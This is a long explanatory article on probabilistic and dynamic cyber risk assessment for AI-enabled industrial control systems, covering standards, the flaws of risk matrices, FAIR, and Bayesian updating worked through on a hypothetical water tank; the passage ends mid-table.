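# Cyber risk analytics for industrial systems that use AI: what dynamic, probabilistic risk models need

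## What is an AI-enabled industrial system, and what is its cyber risk?

Cyber risk analysis for industrial systems examines how a computer attack could harm a plant, how likely that is, and how bad the result would be. In factories, power stations, refineries and water works, computers read sensors, calculate what the equipment should do, and send commands to pumps and valves. Engineers call this combination of computers and the physical process they control a cyber-physical system. Some plants now also use machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from data instead of taking them from an engineer.

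Most plants that assess their cyber risk do so occasionally and record the result. Newer research aims to estimate risk as a probability and update it from hour to hour using live data. Whether anyone should trust that probability depends first on how the plant's computers work and what "risk" means.

### The control loop, the operator and the safety trip

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a sensor in this loop measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller applies a control algorithm to the value and a target, called the set point, to compute a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, carries out the command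 and changes the process. The sensor then measures the changed process and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer built for this job.

Control loops can also be nested, so that one loop's output is the set point of another. A false value in an outer loop can then reach a pump whose own controller is working correctly.

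Operators use a screen, the human-machine interface, to see the current state and history of the process, change set points and adjust the control algorithm. In larger systems, a control centre also polls the field equipment at fixed intervals (Stouffer and colleagues give 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and logs the readings in a database called the historian. A live risk estimate would draw much of its data from this database. This arrangement creates a security problem because the operator's view of the plant passes through the same computers that an attacker would want to control.

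Many hazardous processes have a further layer, the safety trip. When a measurement crosses a preset limit, the trip brings the process to a safe state, for instance by cutting power to a pump. Its sensors, logic and actuators serve only that purpose. Designers historically kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products join the two, which lets the safety system pass information to the control system. This is an advantage, as Stouffer and colleagues note, but joining the two can also give an intruder a route that physical separation blocked.

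### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery at the bottom to the company's business network at the top. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Typical place of AI |
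|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that train the models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to flag odd readings on the spot |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervision of one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
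| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents, and joint analysis of plant and office data |

An intruder who gets in through an office email account starts at level 4 or 5. To move physical equipment, the intruder has to work down to the controllers or persuade someone at a lower level to act. The plant can put a barrier or a detector at each boundary along the way.

### How operational technology differs from office IT

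The lower levels consist of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control industrial equipment. OT increasingly resembles office IT, since Ethernet, internet protocols and remote access have replaced much of the isolated proprietary equipment of earlier decades, but securing it is different from securing office IT.

An office can fix a security weakness by installing a software update overnight and rebooting. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators have to plan a stop days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant must both test the update first, and the plant may need to revalidate the system afterwards. Some controllers depend on operating systems that no longer receive patches. Stouffer and colleagues put the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. Many OT devices lack the memory for security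 software, or lack encryption, error logs and password protection, and a plant that installs third-party security products without the vendor's consent can lose its support contract. A known weakness may therefore remain for years, and the plant has to decide how much it matters in the meantime.

Other remedies are too slow for some control loops. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protection relay in an electricity grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle. One method of authenticating a recording checks it for the faint hum of the mains supply, and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That method might help to verify an operator's spoken instruction, but it can't be used inside the relay's loop.

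OT differs most from office systems in the consequences of failure. The usual worry in an office is the theft or corruption of data, but a wrong command in OT can injure people, wreck equipment or release a chemical. Safety therefore comes first in OT, and a security measure that impairs it is unacceptable. NIST is revising its OT security guidance, a process it opened in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

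### Where machine learning sits today

Industrial engineers have long used statistical models, and they now use machine learning in several ways. A soft sensor estimates a quantity from other measurements when measuring it directly would be slow or expensive. An anomaly detector flags readings or network traffic that differ from normal operation. Predictive maintenance uses the historian's records to forecast when a machine will need repair. A language model can answer an operator's questions or draft a procedure. A learned model can also serve as the controller.

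These roles differ in how directly the model's output affects the equipment. An alarm, repair forecast or recommendation normally goes to a person, who may ignore it. A soft sensor's estimate may go straight into a control loop, as an instrument reading would. A learned controller sends commands directly to the actuators.

That last role is no longer experimental. In October 2025 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that it and the Saudi oil company Aramco had commissioned several AI control agents at a major gas facility. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025), the site is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and the coordinated agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases from the raw gas. They use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and feedback, and are meant to reduce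 energy and chemical use.

A year later Yokogawa made AI a standard part of CENTUM, its control system for whole plants. The new version went on sale on 19 November 2026 with functions named "AI control" and "AI estimation", according to the press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Other vendors are selling AI that assists operators. Emerson has added agents to its Ovation control platform that it says let operators resolve problems faster, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026).

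AI is relevant to industrial cyber risk in three ways, which are often discussed together but need separate treatment. First, plants use AI, such as the Fadhili agents, which somebody might mislead or alter. Second, attackers use AI. Hatami and colleagues describe cloned voices that impersonate an authorised operator and synthetic sensor traces that hide a real fault. Third, analysts use AI to assess the risk, for example by having a model search plant and office data for signs of intrusion.

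AI in the plant, AI used by the attacker and AI in the risk model can occur in any combination. A water works with no machine learning can face an attacker who uses it heavily, and a plant full of learned controllers might have a risk model that an engineer drew by hand. Anomaly detectors cause most of the confusion because they are both part of the plant's software and a source of evidence about attacks. An attacker who corrupts one damages the plant's estimate of its risk, even if the industrial process has not changed.

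### What "risk" means

The definition that much of the engineering literature uses comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who were writing amid public argument over the safety of nuclear reactors. A risk analysis, as Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario s, with a probability p and a consequence x. The risk is the complete list of these triplets:

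R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For an industrial control system, the scenarios might include an intruder changing an alarm threshold, feeding false readings to the operators, or disabling the safety system.

Many organisations use a shorter formula, in which risk is probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars with the certain loss of one dollar, and a plant manager would not treat the two alike. They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios, with the probability and consequence of each. An analyst can order the scenarios by severity, add up their probabilities from the worst one downwards, and plot the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick argued that a full statement of the risk takes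 a family of these curves.

One objection is that no list of scenarios is complete, and that the scenario to fear is the one nobody thought of. Their answer was to add a category called "other" and ask what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened so far. This is sensible for pipe breaks, which people notice. It works less well for intrusions, because an attacker may have been inside a network undetected for months, so a record with no known intrusions is weaker evidence of safety.

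They also separated two ideas that are both called "probability". They used "frequency" for the measurable outcome of repeated trials, and "probability" for a number that expresses a state of knowledge. To fix the scale, they imagined a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before the draw, that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. Such a number can apply to an event that has never occurred. Many attacks on industrial plants require this kind of probability because they leave no long record from which to calculate a frequency.

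### What "probabilistic" and "dynamic" add

A probabilistic assessment uses numbers to answer the second question, where many assessments use labels such as "high" or "medium". An analyst can combine these numbers along a chain of events using the rules of probability, and can later compare them with what happened.

Dynamic risk assessment revises a plant's risk estimate as new data arrive. The probability of scenario i becomes pᵢ(t), its probability given everything observed up to time t. This applies Kaplan and Garrick's view that risk is relative to the observer's knowledge, so it changes when that knowledge changes, even if the physical situation stays the same. In their example, a man would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know that other people had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

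Engineers also use "dynamic" to refer to the order and timing of events within a scenario, as in dynamic probabilistic risk assessment (DPRA). DPRA simulates many timed sequences of failures, attacks and human actions in a physical model of the plant, and it can run without live data.

The rule for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let C stand for "the controller is compromised", meaning that an attacker can read or change what it does, and let E stand for a piece of evidence, such as an alarm. In words:

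posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, where P(C | E) is the probability of C given E:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is with an attack than without one. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / P(E). The same rule holds for "not C", and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest quantity to know.

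Suppose the prior odds that a statement is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. We then observe evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning it is 8 times as probable if the statement is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Evidence that is equally probable whether the statement is true or false has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however alarming it looks. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its ratio must be calculated given the first piece.

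### The running example: a water tank

The calculations from here on use a small hypothetical system with illustrative numbers. A pump fills a water tank. A level sensor reports the water level to the pump's controller, and a soft sensor estimates the same level from other measurements. Two anomaly detectors check for signs of attack, an operator monitors the process on a screen, and a separate safety trip should stop the filling at a high limit. An attacker who has compromised the controller can make the pump overfill the tank.

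| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the controller is compromised, before any evidence | 1 in 10,000 |
| Compromised hours in which each detector alarms | 90% |
| Normal hours in which each detector alarms | 1% |
| Free volume in the tank | 30 cubic metres |
| Filling rate if an attacker misuses the pump | 20 cubic metres per hour |
| Demands on which the safety trip fails | 1 in 100 |

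The physical quantities among these figures come from a tape measure and a flow meter. The detector rates and the trip's failure rate are frequencies in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, so an owner with enough time could measure them by staging attacks, counting alarms in months without attacks and testing the trip. The 1 in 10,000 is a probability in their sense. It expresses what an analyst believes before any alarm has come in, and nobody can measure it by counting events at a single tank.

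## How is this risk assessed today?

Plant owners usually assess cyber risk by following a published procedure. Engineers and security staff list what could go wrong and rate each item, and the owner approves the result. The main standard for industrial control systems is part 3-2 of the IEC 62443 series, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020). Singapore adopted it as a national standard in Singapore Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026). The US counterpart is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers computer systems in general. The operational technology (OT) guide by Stouffer and colleagues applies the same ideas to plants.

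### The assessment, step by step

The team first defines the system it will assess and finds every way into it. For the water tank, that means the pump, its controller, the two level measurements, the operator's screen and the safety trip, plus any connection through which a vendor or an office computer can reach them.

The next step is a quick initial assessment. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standard, describes how the team sets the likelihood of an attack to one and considers only the worst possible consequence, which for the tank is an overfill. This is quick because the team postpones the hardest question, which is how likely the attack is.

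The team then divides the equipment into zones, groups of devices with similar security needs. Zones are linked by communication channels called conduits, where the plant can place a firewall or a device that passes data in only one direction. IEC has separate provisions for keeping business computers apart from control equipment and for isolating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices such as a technician's laptop, and devices that connect through outside networks. In the tank example, the safety trip gets its own zone so that an intruder in the pump's controller can't easily disable it too.

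If the initial risk is higher than the owner will tolerate, the team assesses the zone in detail. IEC splits this work into thirteen steps. The team identifies threats and weaknesses, works out the consequences, and rates the likelihood and the risk as if the plant had no protection. From this it sets a target security level for the zone. It then rates the risk again with the existing protections included, and adds more protections if the remaining risk is still too high. The team writes down the security requirements and its assumptions, and the owner approves them.

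Listing the threats can overwhelm the people who know the plant best. ISAGCA describes assessments in which plant staff had to review more than 300 routes of attack, many described in terms they didn't know. It recommends starting from six broad areas: people, suppliers, communications, physical access, software and hardware.

NIST recommends that the team estimate the likelihood of an attack by combining two ratings. The first is the likelihood that somebody will attempt an attack within a stated period, such as the next year, judged from the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. The second is the likelihood that an attempt will cause harm. Stouffer and colleagues provide a grid for combining the ratings on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

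Suppose the tank's team rates the chance of an attempt as "low". Without the safety trip, an attempt would very probably cause an overfill, so the chance of harm is "very high", and the grid combines the two ratings into "moderate". With the trip, the team might rate the chance of harm as "low", which lowers the combined rating to "low". The trip works on 99 of 100 demands, so if the intruder can't reach it, an overfill becomes about a hundred times less likely, but the combined rating drops by only one step.

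Consequence ratings work in a similar way. In the sample scale from Stouffer and colleagues, a death on site is a high impact, a major injury or lost workday is moderate, and an injury that needs only first aid is low. They also recommend counting protections that contain no computer, such as a mechanical relief valve, because these can limit the damage even when an attacker controls every digital device. Some of these protections are slow, however, such as a hand-operated valve at a remote site, which helps only if somebody reaches it in time.

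Practitioners disagree about how to rate likelihood. A safety engineer may work with an event that is tolerable once in 10,000 years, while IT staff may count hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions in one year. According to ISAGCA, industry has no well-maintained record of cyber incidents to connect the two. Some experts therefore set the likelihood to one for every risk and rank risks by consequence alone. Others estimate likelihood conservatively from the skill and access an attack would require. The first approach leaves a plant with no probability to update from live data.

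### What a risk matrix can get wrong

Most teams rate risk with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or label in each cell. The oil and gas industry has used risk matrices heavily. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that a search for the term in one technical library returned 527 papers. IEC includes example matrices in four sizes, from three by three to five by five, in a non-binding annex.

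The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which examines their mathematical properties. One of its examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), compares two fuel leaks using a matrix from a US military standard. Both leaks happen often enough to get the top frequency rating, so the matrix ranks them by the size of a single spill.

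| Leak | Rating in the matrix | Fuel lost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | Medium | 52.5 pounds |
| 10 pounds, once a week | High | 10 pounds |

The first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second. A manager who followed the matrix would fix the smaller leak first.

This could be an unlucky choice of categories, but Cox showed that the fault can be systematic. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the argument with a matrix of two rows and two columns. Score frequency and severity from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 "high", and let risk be frequency times severity. The matrix gives "low" when both scores are low and "medium" when exactly one is high. Now suppose that the worse an event is, the rarer it is, according to the rule

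frequency = 0.75 − severity

The matrix labels a hazard with severity 0.375 and frequency 0.375 "low", and its risk is 0.14. It labels a hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. Among hazards whose severity and frequency add up to 0.75, every "low" hazard has a risk of at least 0.125, and every "medium" hazard has less. The matrix therefore always ranks a "low" and a "medium" hazard from this group in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

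Cox's result depends on severity falling as frequency rises, which is common in industrial cyber risk. Stouffer and colleagues contrast automated scanning of internet-connected equipment, which is very likely and does little harm, with a state disrupting a supply chain, which is unlikely and could be severe. Safety work also tends to produce this pattern, because companies put most effort into making the worst accidents rare.

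It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.81). The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, although the risks it labelled "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked risks wrongly only after the researchers added four hypothetical ones from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Their test favoured the matrix because they had measured frequencies, whereas a team rating cyberattacks on a tank has to guess them.

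Ratings also vary between assessors. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after long reflection, which they traced to differences in beliefs and worldview that assessors seldom state.

Some teams replace the labels with numbers and multiply them, which makes the result look calculated. As Krisper points out, the numbers only show order, so a likelihood of 4 need not be twice a likelihood of 2, and the product has no unit. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) describes a typical IT security scheme in which two scenarios can get the same score even though their risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

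### FAIR: simulating frequency and loss

Factor analysis of information risk (FAIR) is the best-known alternative. It keeps the likelihood and impact of a risk matrix but measures them as the number of harmful events expected per year and the money each would cost.

The analyst calculates loss event frequency by multiplying two factors. Threat event frequency is how often somebody attempts an attack. Vulnerability, as FAIR defines it, is the probability that an attempt succeeds, which depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the strength of the defence. If a plant faces ten serious attempts a year and 2% succeed, it should expect 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years.

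An average like this leaves out most of what an owner needs to know, so the analyst gives a range for each input. A computer then simulates thousands of years. For each year, it draws an attempt rate and a success rate from their ranges, generates a number of successful attacks, and draws a cost for each. With an expected 0.2 loss events a year, about 82 of every 100 years have no loss, and a few have a very large one. Sorting the years by total loss gives the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted, which the owner can compare with the loss the company will accept.

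FAIR would rank the two fuel leaks correctly, because it multiplies the ounces lost per spill by the number of spills. But it doesn't supply the attempt rate, and NIST warns that a quantitative assessment is much less rigorous when it contains hidden subjective judgements. FAIR's advantage is that two analysts who disagree can see that one assumed ten attempts a year and the other fifty, which they couldn't see if both had written "moderate". By default, FAIR's ranges, like matrix ratings, change only when somebody enters new ones.

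### Stale results, and the case for keeping the method

Suppose the tank's team finishes its risk assessment in January. In March a contractor adds a remote connection to the controller, and in May one of the anomaly detectors goes off at night, but the assessment on file still lists the risk as "low".

NIST's guide says the usefulness of any assessment is "bounded in time" because systems, threats and surroundings change, and it includes a step for keeping results up to date. Stouffer and colleagues write that OT risk assessments typically report on a single point in time, and that many plants monitor their systems for cyber activity without having settled how often to do it. The procedure provides for updates, but each one requires people to meet again and redo the ratings, and no standard step turns the detector's alarm in May into an updated risk estimate.

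Defenders of the method can reply that it is cheap and that plants change slowly. ISAGCA notes that the controls engineers who often look after security have little time for it, and NIST accepts that the expert time and tools needed for a quantitative assessment can cost more than the result is worth. A workshop also brings together people who rarely talk to each other. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists the discussion a matrix provokes as one of its benefits, and that discussion can be more useful than the rating.

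A tank keeps the same volume and pump for years, so a careful study of what an overfill would do stays valid for a long time. But the chance that an attacker has compromised the controller can change overnight. This suggests keeping occasional assessments for consequences and protections, and looking for a live method mainly for the probability of compromise.

Defenders of risk matrices also value the written record, since an auditor can read a matrix and its list of scenarios years later. *Reproducing a Security Risk Assessment Using Computer Aided Design* (2025) tested this by using a modelling tool called TRADES to rebuild an assessment that Bolbot and colleagues had published in 2020. The rebuilt matrix was equivalent to the original for practical purposes. However, when the tool automatically placed the scenarios that the original had listed as high-risk, one fell outside the matrix's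 red zone for high risks. The original also didn't explain how its security measures reduced the risk of particular scenarios. An outsider could therefore check the ratings but not the reasoning about security measures.

### The call for live analytics

From 2019 to 2024, Petar Radanliev and David De Roure of the University of Oxford and their colleagues wrote a series of papers calling for more ambitious risk analytics that would use AI and live data from connected devices. The papers focused on the internet of things, meaning sensors, machines and other everyday equipment with a network connection.

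*Cyber risk at the edge* (2020) reviews 173 academic and industry papers and compares five national or industry programmes for digital manufacturing. It proposes a "cognition engine" in which machine learning, running on computers close to the devices, would predict cyber risk from real-time data. It also notes that existing models calculate the loss to each company separately and leave out the infrastructure that companies in a supply chain share. The article describes the engine as developed, tested and verified, but the testing it reports is engagement with the user community, which can show whether people find a design sensible but not whether its predictions are right.

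Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020) describe the method more clearly in *Dynamic real-time risk analytics of uncontrollable states in complex internet of things*. They compared 12 existing approaches to cyber risk assessment, including FAIR and NIST's framework, and held four workshops with engineers from Cisco Systems and Fujitsu. The workshops used controlled convergence, an engineering design technique in which experts compare competing ideas against fixed criteria. The engineers confirmed the concepts they thought valid, merged duplicates and deleted those that conflicted.

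The result was a goal-oriented dependency model. An analyst starts from a goal, such as penetration testing of connected devices, and breaks it into an objective (simulate attacks on the devices) and then into a measurable task that can generate data (run regular tests and scans for unprotected systems). The analyst also maps which services depend on which others. In one diagram, the failure of a single service at the sensor level spreads to four services in the network and four in the applications above it. Radanliev and colleagues call goals that have no probability data of their own "uncontrollable". The model would infer the state of these goals from the goals connected to them, using a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities.

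Radanliev and colleagues developed a method on paper, consisting of the breakdown of goals, a spreadsheet that sorts statements by how much evidence supports them, the dependency diagram and the general probability formulas. They left the probabilities, data feeds and testing to others. They propose real-time updating, writing that the model "can provide" a live assessment as devices send new data, but they report no run on live data and no trial at a plant. They also cite a finding that Bayesian networks are more accurate than FAIR in some cases, but it comes from a separate study, not a test of their own model.

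### Fifty dynamic models

Many researchers have written models that calculate a changing risk. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Cybersecurity*, Cheimonidis and Rantos (2023) reviewed 50 of them, covering office networks as well as industrial systems, and placed 47% in a category for AI and machine learning. That category is broad and includes Bayesian networks and attack trees, which an engineer can draw by hand. The models in it differ mainly in how new data change the estimate.

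| Method | How the estimate changes | Example of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | An alert changes the probability of each linked event | Simulated chemical reactor |
| Attack trees and graphs | Alerts indicate how far an intruder has got, and the model calculates the likely next steps | Data from scans of an industrial supervision system |
| Neural networks | A trained network classifies the current situation | Simulated smart city with five types of attack |
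| Artificial immunity | A score rises while detectors report an attack and falls when traffic is normal | Data from an attack on Bitcoin users |

One of the Bayesian models, which is similar to the tank example, covers a simplified water supply made up of several stations. Each station has a Bayesian network that takes in alerts from an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches for signs of attack, and calculates the probability that the station can still do its job. The model combines these probabilities into a risk for the whole supply, then recommends countermeasures by comparing their benefits after costs.

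Intrusion alerts are the most common live input in the industrial models. The inputs that change more slowly are lists of known software weaknesses, often with severity scores, and expert opinion about how one event leads to another. Some models, including the one for the chemical reactor, also use alarms from anomaly detectors that monitor the physical process. A model that uses only network alerts will miss an intruder whose traffic looks ordinary, even if the water level is visibly wrong.

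The demonstrations rely heavily on simulations, synthetic data and small worked examples. The smart-city model sorted at best 97% of simulated cases correctly, but an owner would want to know whether an attack is under way in about one in ten of the cases where a model gives a 10% chance of attack.

More recent reviews also identify problems with how organisations use these methods. Companies have many overlapping frameworks to choose from and little guidance on which to pick. Their monitoring data are poorly connected to how managers make decisions about risk, and analysts have few ready-made scenarios they can reuse across systems. There are still few models that link continuous evidence to a risk estimate and are simple enough to explain to the person who has to act on it.

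## How does live data become a probability of attack?

Bayes' rule turns a detector's alarm into a new risk estimate, a step the usual assessment procedure lacks. The water tank example shows how much a single alarm should change the estimate, and why the answer surprises most people.

### What one alarm is worth

The tank's controller starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Each detector alarms in 90% of compromised hours and 1% of normal ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. One alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

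An hour without alerts is also evidence, because a detector raises no alert in 10% of compromised hours and 99% of normal hours. The ratio is about 0.1, so an hour without alerts cuts the odds of compromise roughly tenfold.

| What happened | Likelihood ratio | Odds of compromise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | none | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| One alarm | 90 | 90 to 9,999 | 0.9% |
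| Alarms from both detectors, if independent | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 to 9,999 | 45% |
| One alarm, then a quiet hour | 90 × 0.101 = 9.1 | 9.1 to 9,999 | 0.09% |

The 0.09% ignores the small chance that a new compromise begins during the quiet hour. The 0.9% uses only one detector. If the other detector was running and raised no alert in the same hour, that also lowers the 0.9% to 0.09%.

The probability that the controller is compromised after one alarm is about 0.9%, well below the 90% or so that many people would guess because the detector catches 90% of attacks. In a million hours, the controller would be compromised for about 100 hours and normal for 999,900. The detector would alarm in 90 of the compromised hours and 9,999 of the normal ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms would be real. Both detectors would alarm together in 81 compromised hours and about 100 normal ones, so the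 probability after both alarm is about 45%.

Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy: people judge a result by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to computer security. In its first example, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, so a positive result from a 99% accurate test means only about a 1% chance of being ill. Its second example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one record in 100,000. At that false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

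The same is true of the tank's detectors. If each one caught every attack, the probability of a compromise after one alarm would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 8%. For a single alarm to make a compromise as likely as not, a detector could give a false alarm in only about one of every 11,000 normal hours, or once every 15 months.

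The number of decisions a detector makes matters as much as its error rate. The tank's detectors decide once an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm about every four days. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks that flood an OT network with traffic. It judges every network flow, meaning one exchange between two devices, and the paper assumes 340 flows a second. On one set of benchmark data, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 1% would give about 7,400 false alerts an hour. If one flow in a thousand belonged to an attack, only 14% of alerts would be real. A limit of 0.1% would cut the false alerts to about 310 an hour and raise the share of real ones to 79%. The detector then missed slightly more of the attack traffic, 0.11% instead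 of 0.08%. Alemayehu and colleagues found that the choice of limit mattered far more than the choice of model.

An accurate alert may also report a different event from the one that concerns the plant. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts that reached a working security operations centre, a team that monitors computer networks for attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) gives their figures of between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason. An alert about a failed attempt is correct, but it is weak evidence that anyone has compromised the tank's controller. An analyst therefore has to state the hypothesis before working out the alert's likelihood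 ratio for it.

### A small Bayesian network

The calculation so far has only one unknown, the state of the controller. The tank's owner also wants to know whether an intruder is elsewhere on the network and how likely an overflow is. A Bayesian network can be used to calculate all three probabilities together. It is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values.

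A network for the tank has a chain of four nodes, with the two detectors attached to the controller. The figures for entry, the controller and the pump command are new and illustrative, chosen so that the controller's starting probability is still 1 in 10,000.

| Node | Direct cause | Probability table |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: an intruder is on the plant network | none | 0.1% |
| Controller: an attacker has compromised it | Entry | 10% with an intruder on the network, 0% without |
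| Pump command: the controller orders dangerous overfilling | Controller | 50% if compromised, 0.001% if not |
| Overflow: the tank spills | Pump command | 1% after a dangerous command, because the safety trip fails 1 time in 100; 0% otherwise |
| Each detector's alarm | Controller | 90% if compromised, 1% if not |

Let N stand for an intruder on the network, C for a compromised controller, M for a dangerous pump command and O for an overflow. The probability of any complete sequence is the product of one entry from each table:

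P(N, C, M, O) = P(N) × P(C | N) × P(M | C) × P(O | M)

Specifying the probability of every combination of the six yes-or-no variables, including the two alarms, would take 63 numbers. The network needs only 11, because each variable depends only on its direct cause.

When evidence arrives, a program fixes the observed node at its observed value. It then adds up the products for every remaining combination and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. This changes the probabilities of both causes and effects. After one alarm, the probability of an intruder on the network rises from 0.1% to 0.98%, that of a dangerous pump command from 0.006% to 0.45%, and that of an overflow from 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 22,000.

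Evidence at another node can greatly change the probability of compromise after an alarm. Suppose that security staff find an intruder's software on a computer in the plant network. This immediately raises the probability that the controller is compromised to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An alarm then multiplies those odds by 90, giving 10 to 1, or 91%. Without evidence of an intruder, the same alarm gave a probability of 0.9%.

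Evidence from the physical process can be even stronger. If the operator sees that the controller has ordered dangerous overfilling, the probability of compromise rises to 83%, since a healthy controller almost never gives that order. If a technician then finds a failed component that would have produced the order by itself, the analyst can add this fault to the network as a second cause of the pump command. The order then no longer counts as evidence of an attack, and the probability of compromise falls back to 0.01%. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". A list of separate scores for each risk can't reproduce it, because it depends on treating the fault and the attack as alternative explanations for the same event.

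### Adding time

A controller that an attacker holds at noon is probably still compromised at one o'clock. A dynamic Bayesian network represents this by repeating the network for each time step and adding arrows from one step to the next. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to nuclear power plant operators, defines the model as a network for the first step and a set of links between consecutive steps. Analysts usually assume that the structure and the probability tables stay the same over time, and that the past affects the next step only through the current one.

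A program that follows live data repeats two calculations. Let Xₜ be the state of the system in hour t, let x and y be possible states, and let eₜ be the evidence from hour t. The notation e₁:ₜ means all the evidence from hour 1 to hour t. The first calculation predicts the state before the new evidence arrives:

P(Xₜ = x | e₁:ₜ₋₁) = Σ over y of P(Xₜ = x | Xₜ₋₁ = y) × P(Xₜ₋₁ = y | e₁:ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every state y that the system could have been in an hour earlier. The second calculation updates the prediction with the new evidence:

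P(Xₜ = x | e₁:ₜ) = P(eₜ | Xₜ = x) × P(Xₜ = x | e₁:ₜ₋₁) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerator over all states x, makes the probabilities add up to one. The program needs to keep only the latest estimate, which already contains everything relevant from earlier hours.

For the tank, the state is either "compromised" or "normal". Assume that a normal controller has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming compromised in any hour, or about once in 114 years, and that an attacker who gets in stays. The table follows one detector that is quiet for a day, alarms for three hours in a row and is then quiet again.

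| Hour | Detector | Probability before the reading | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
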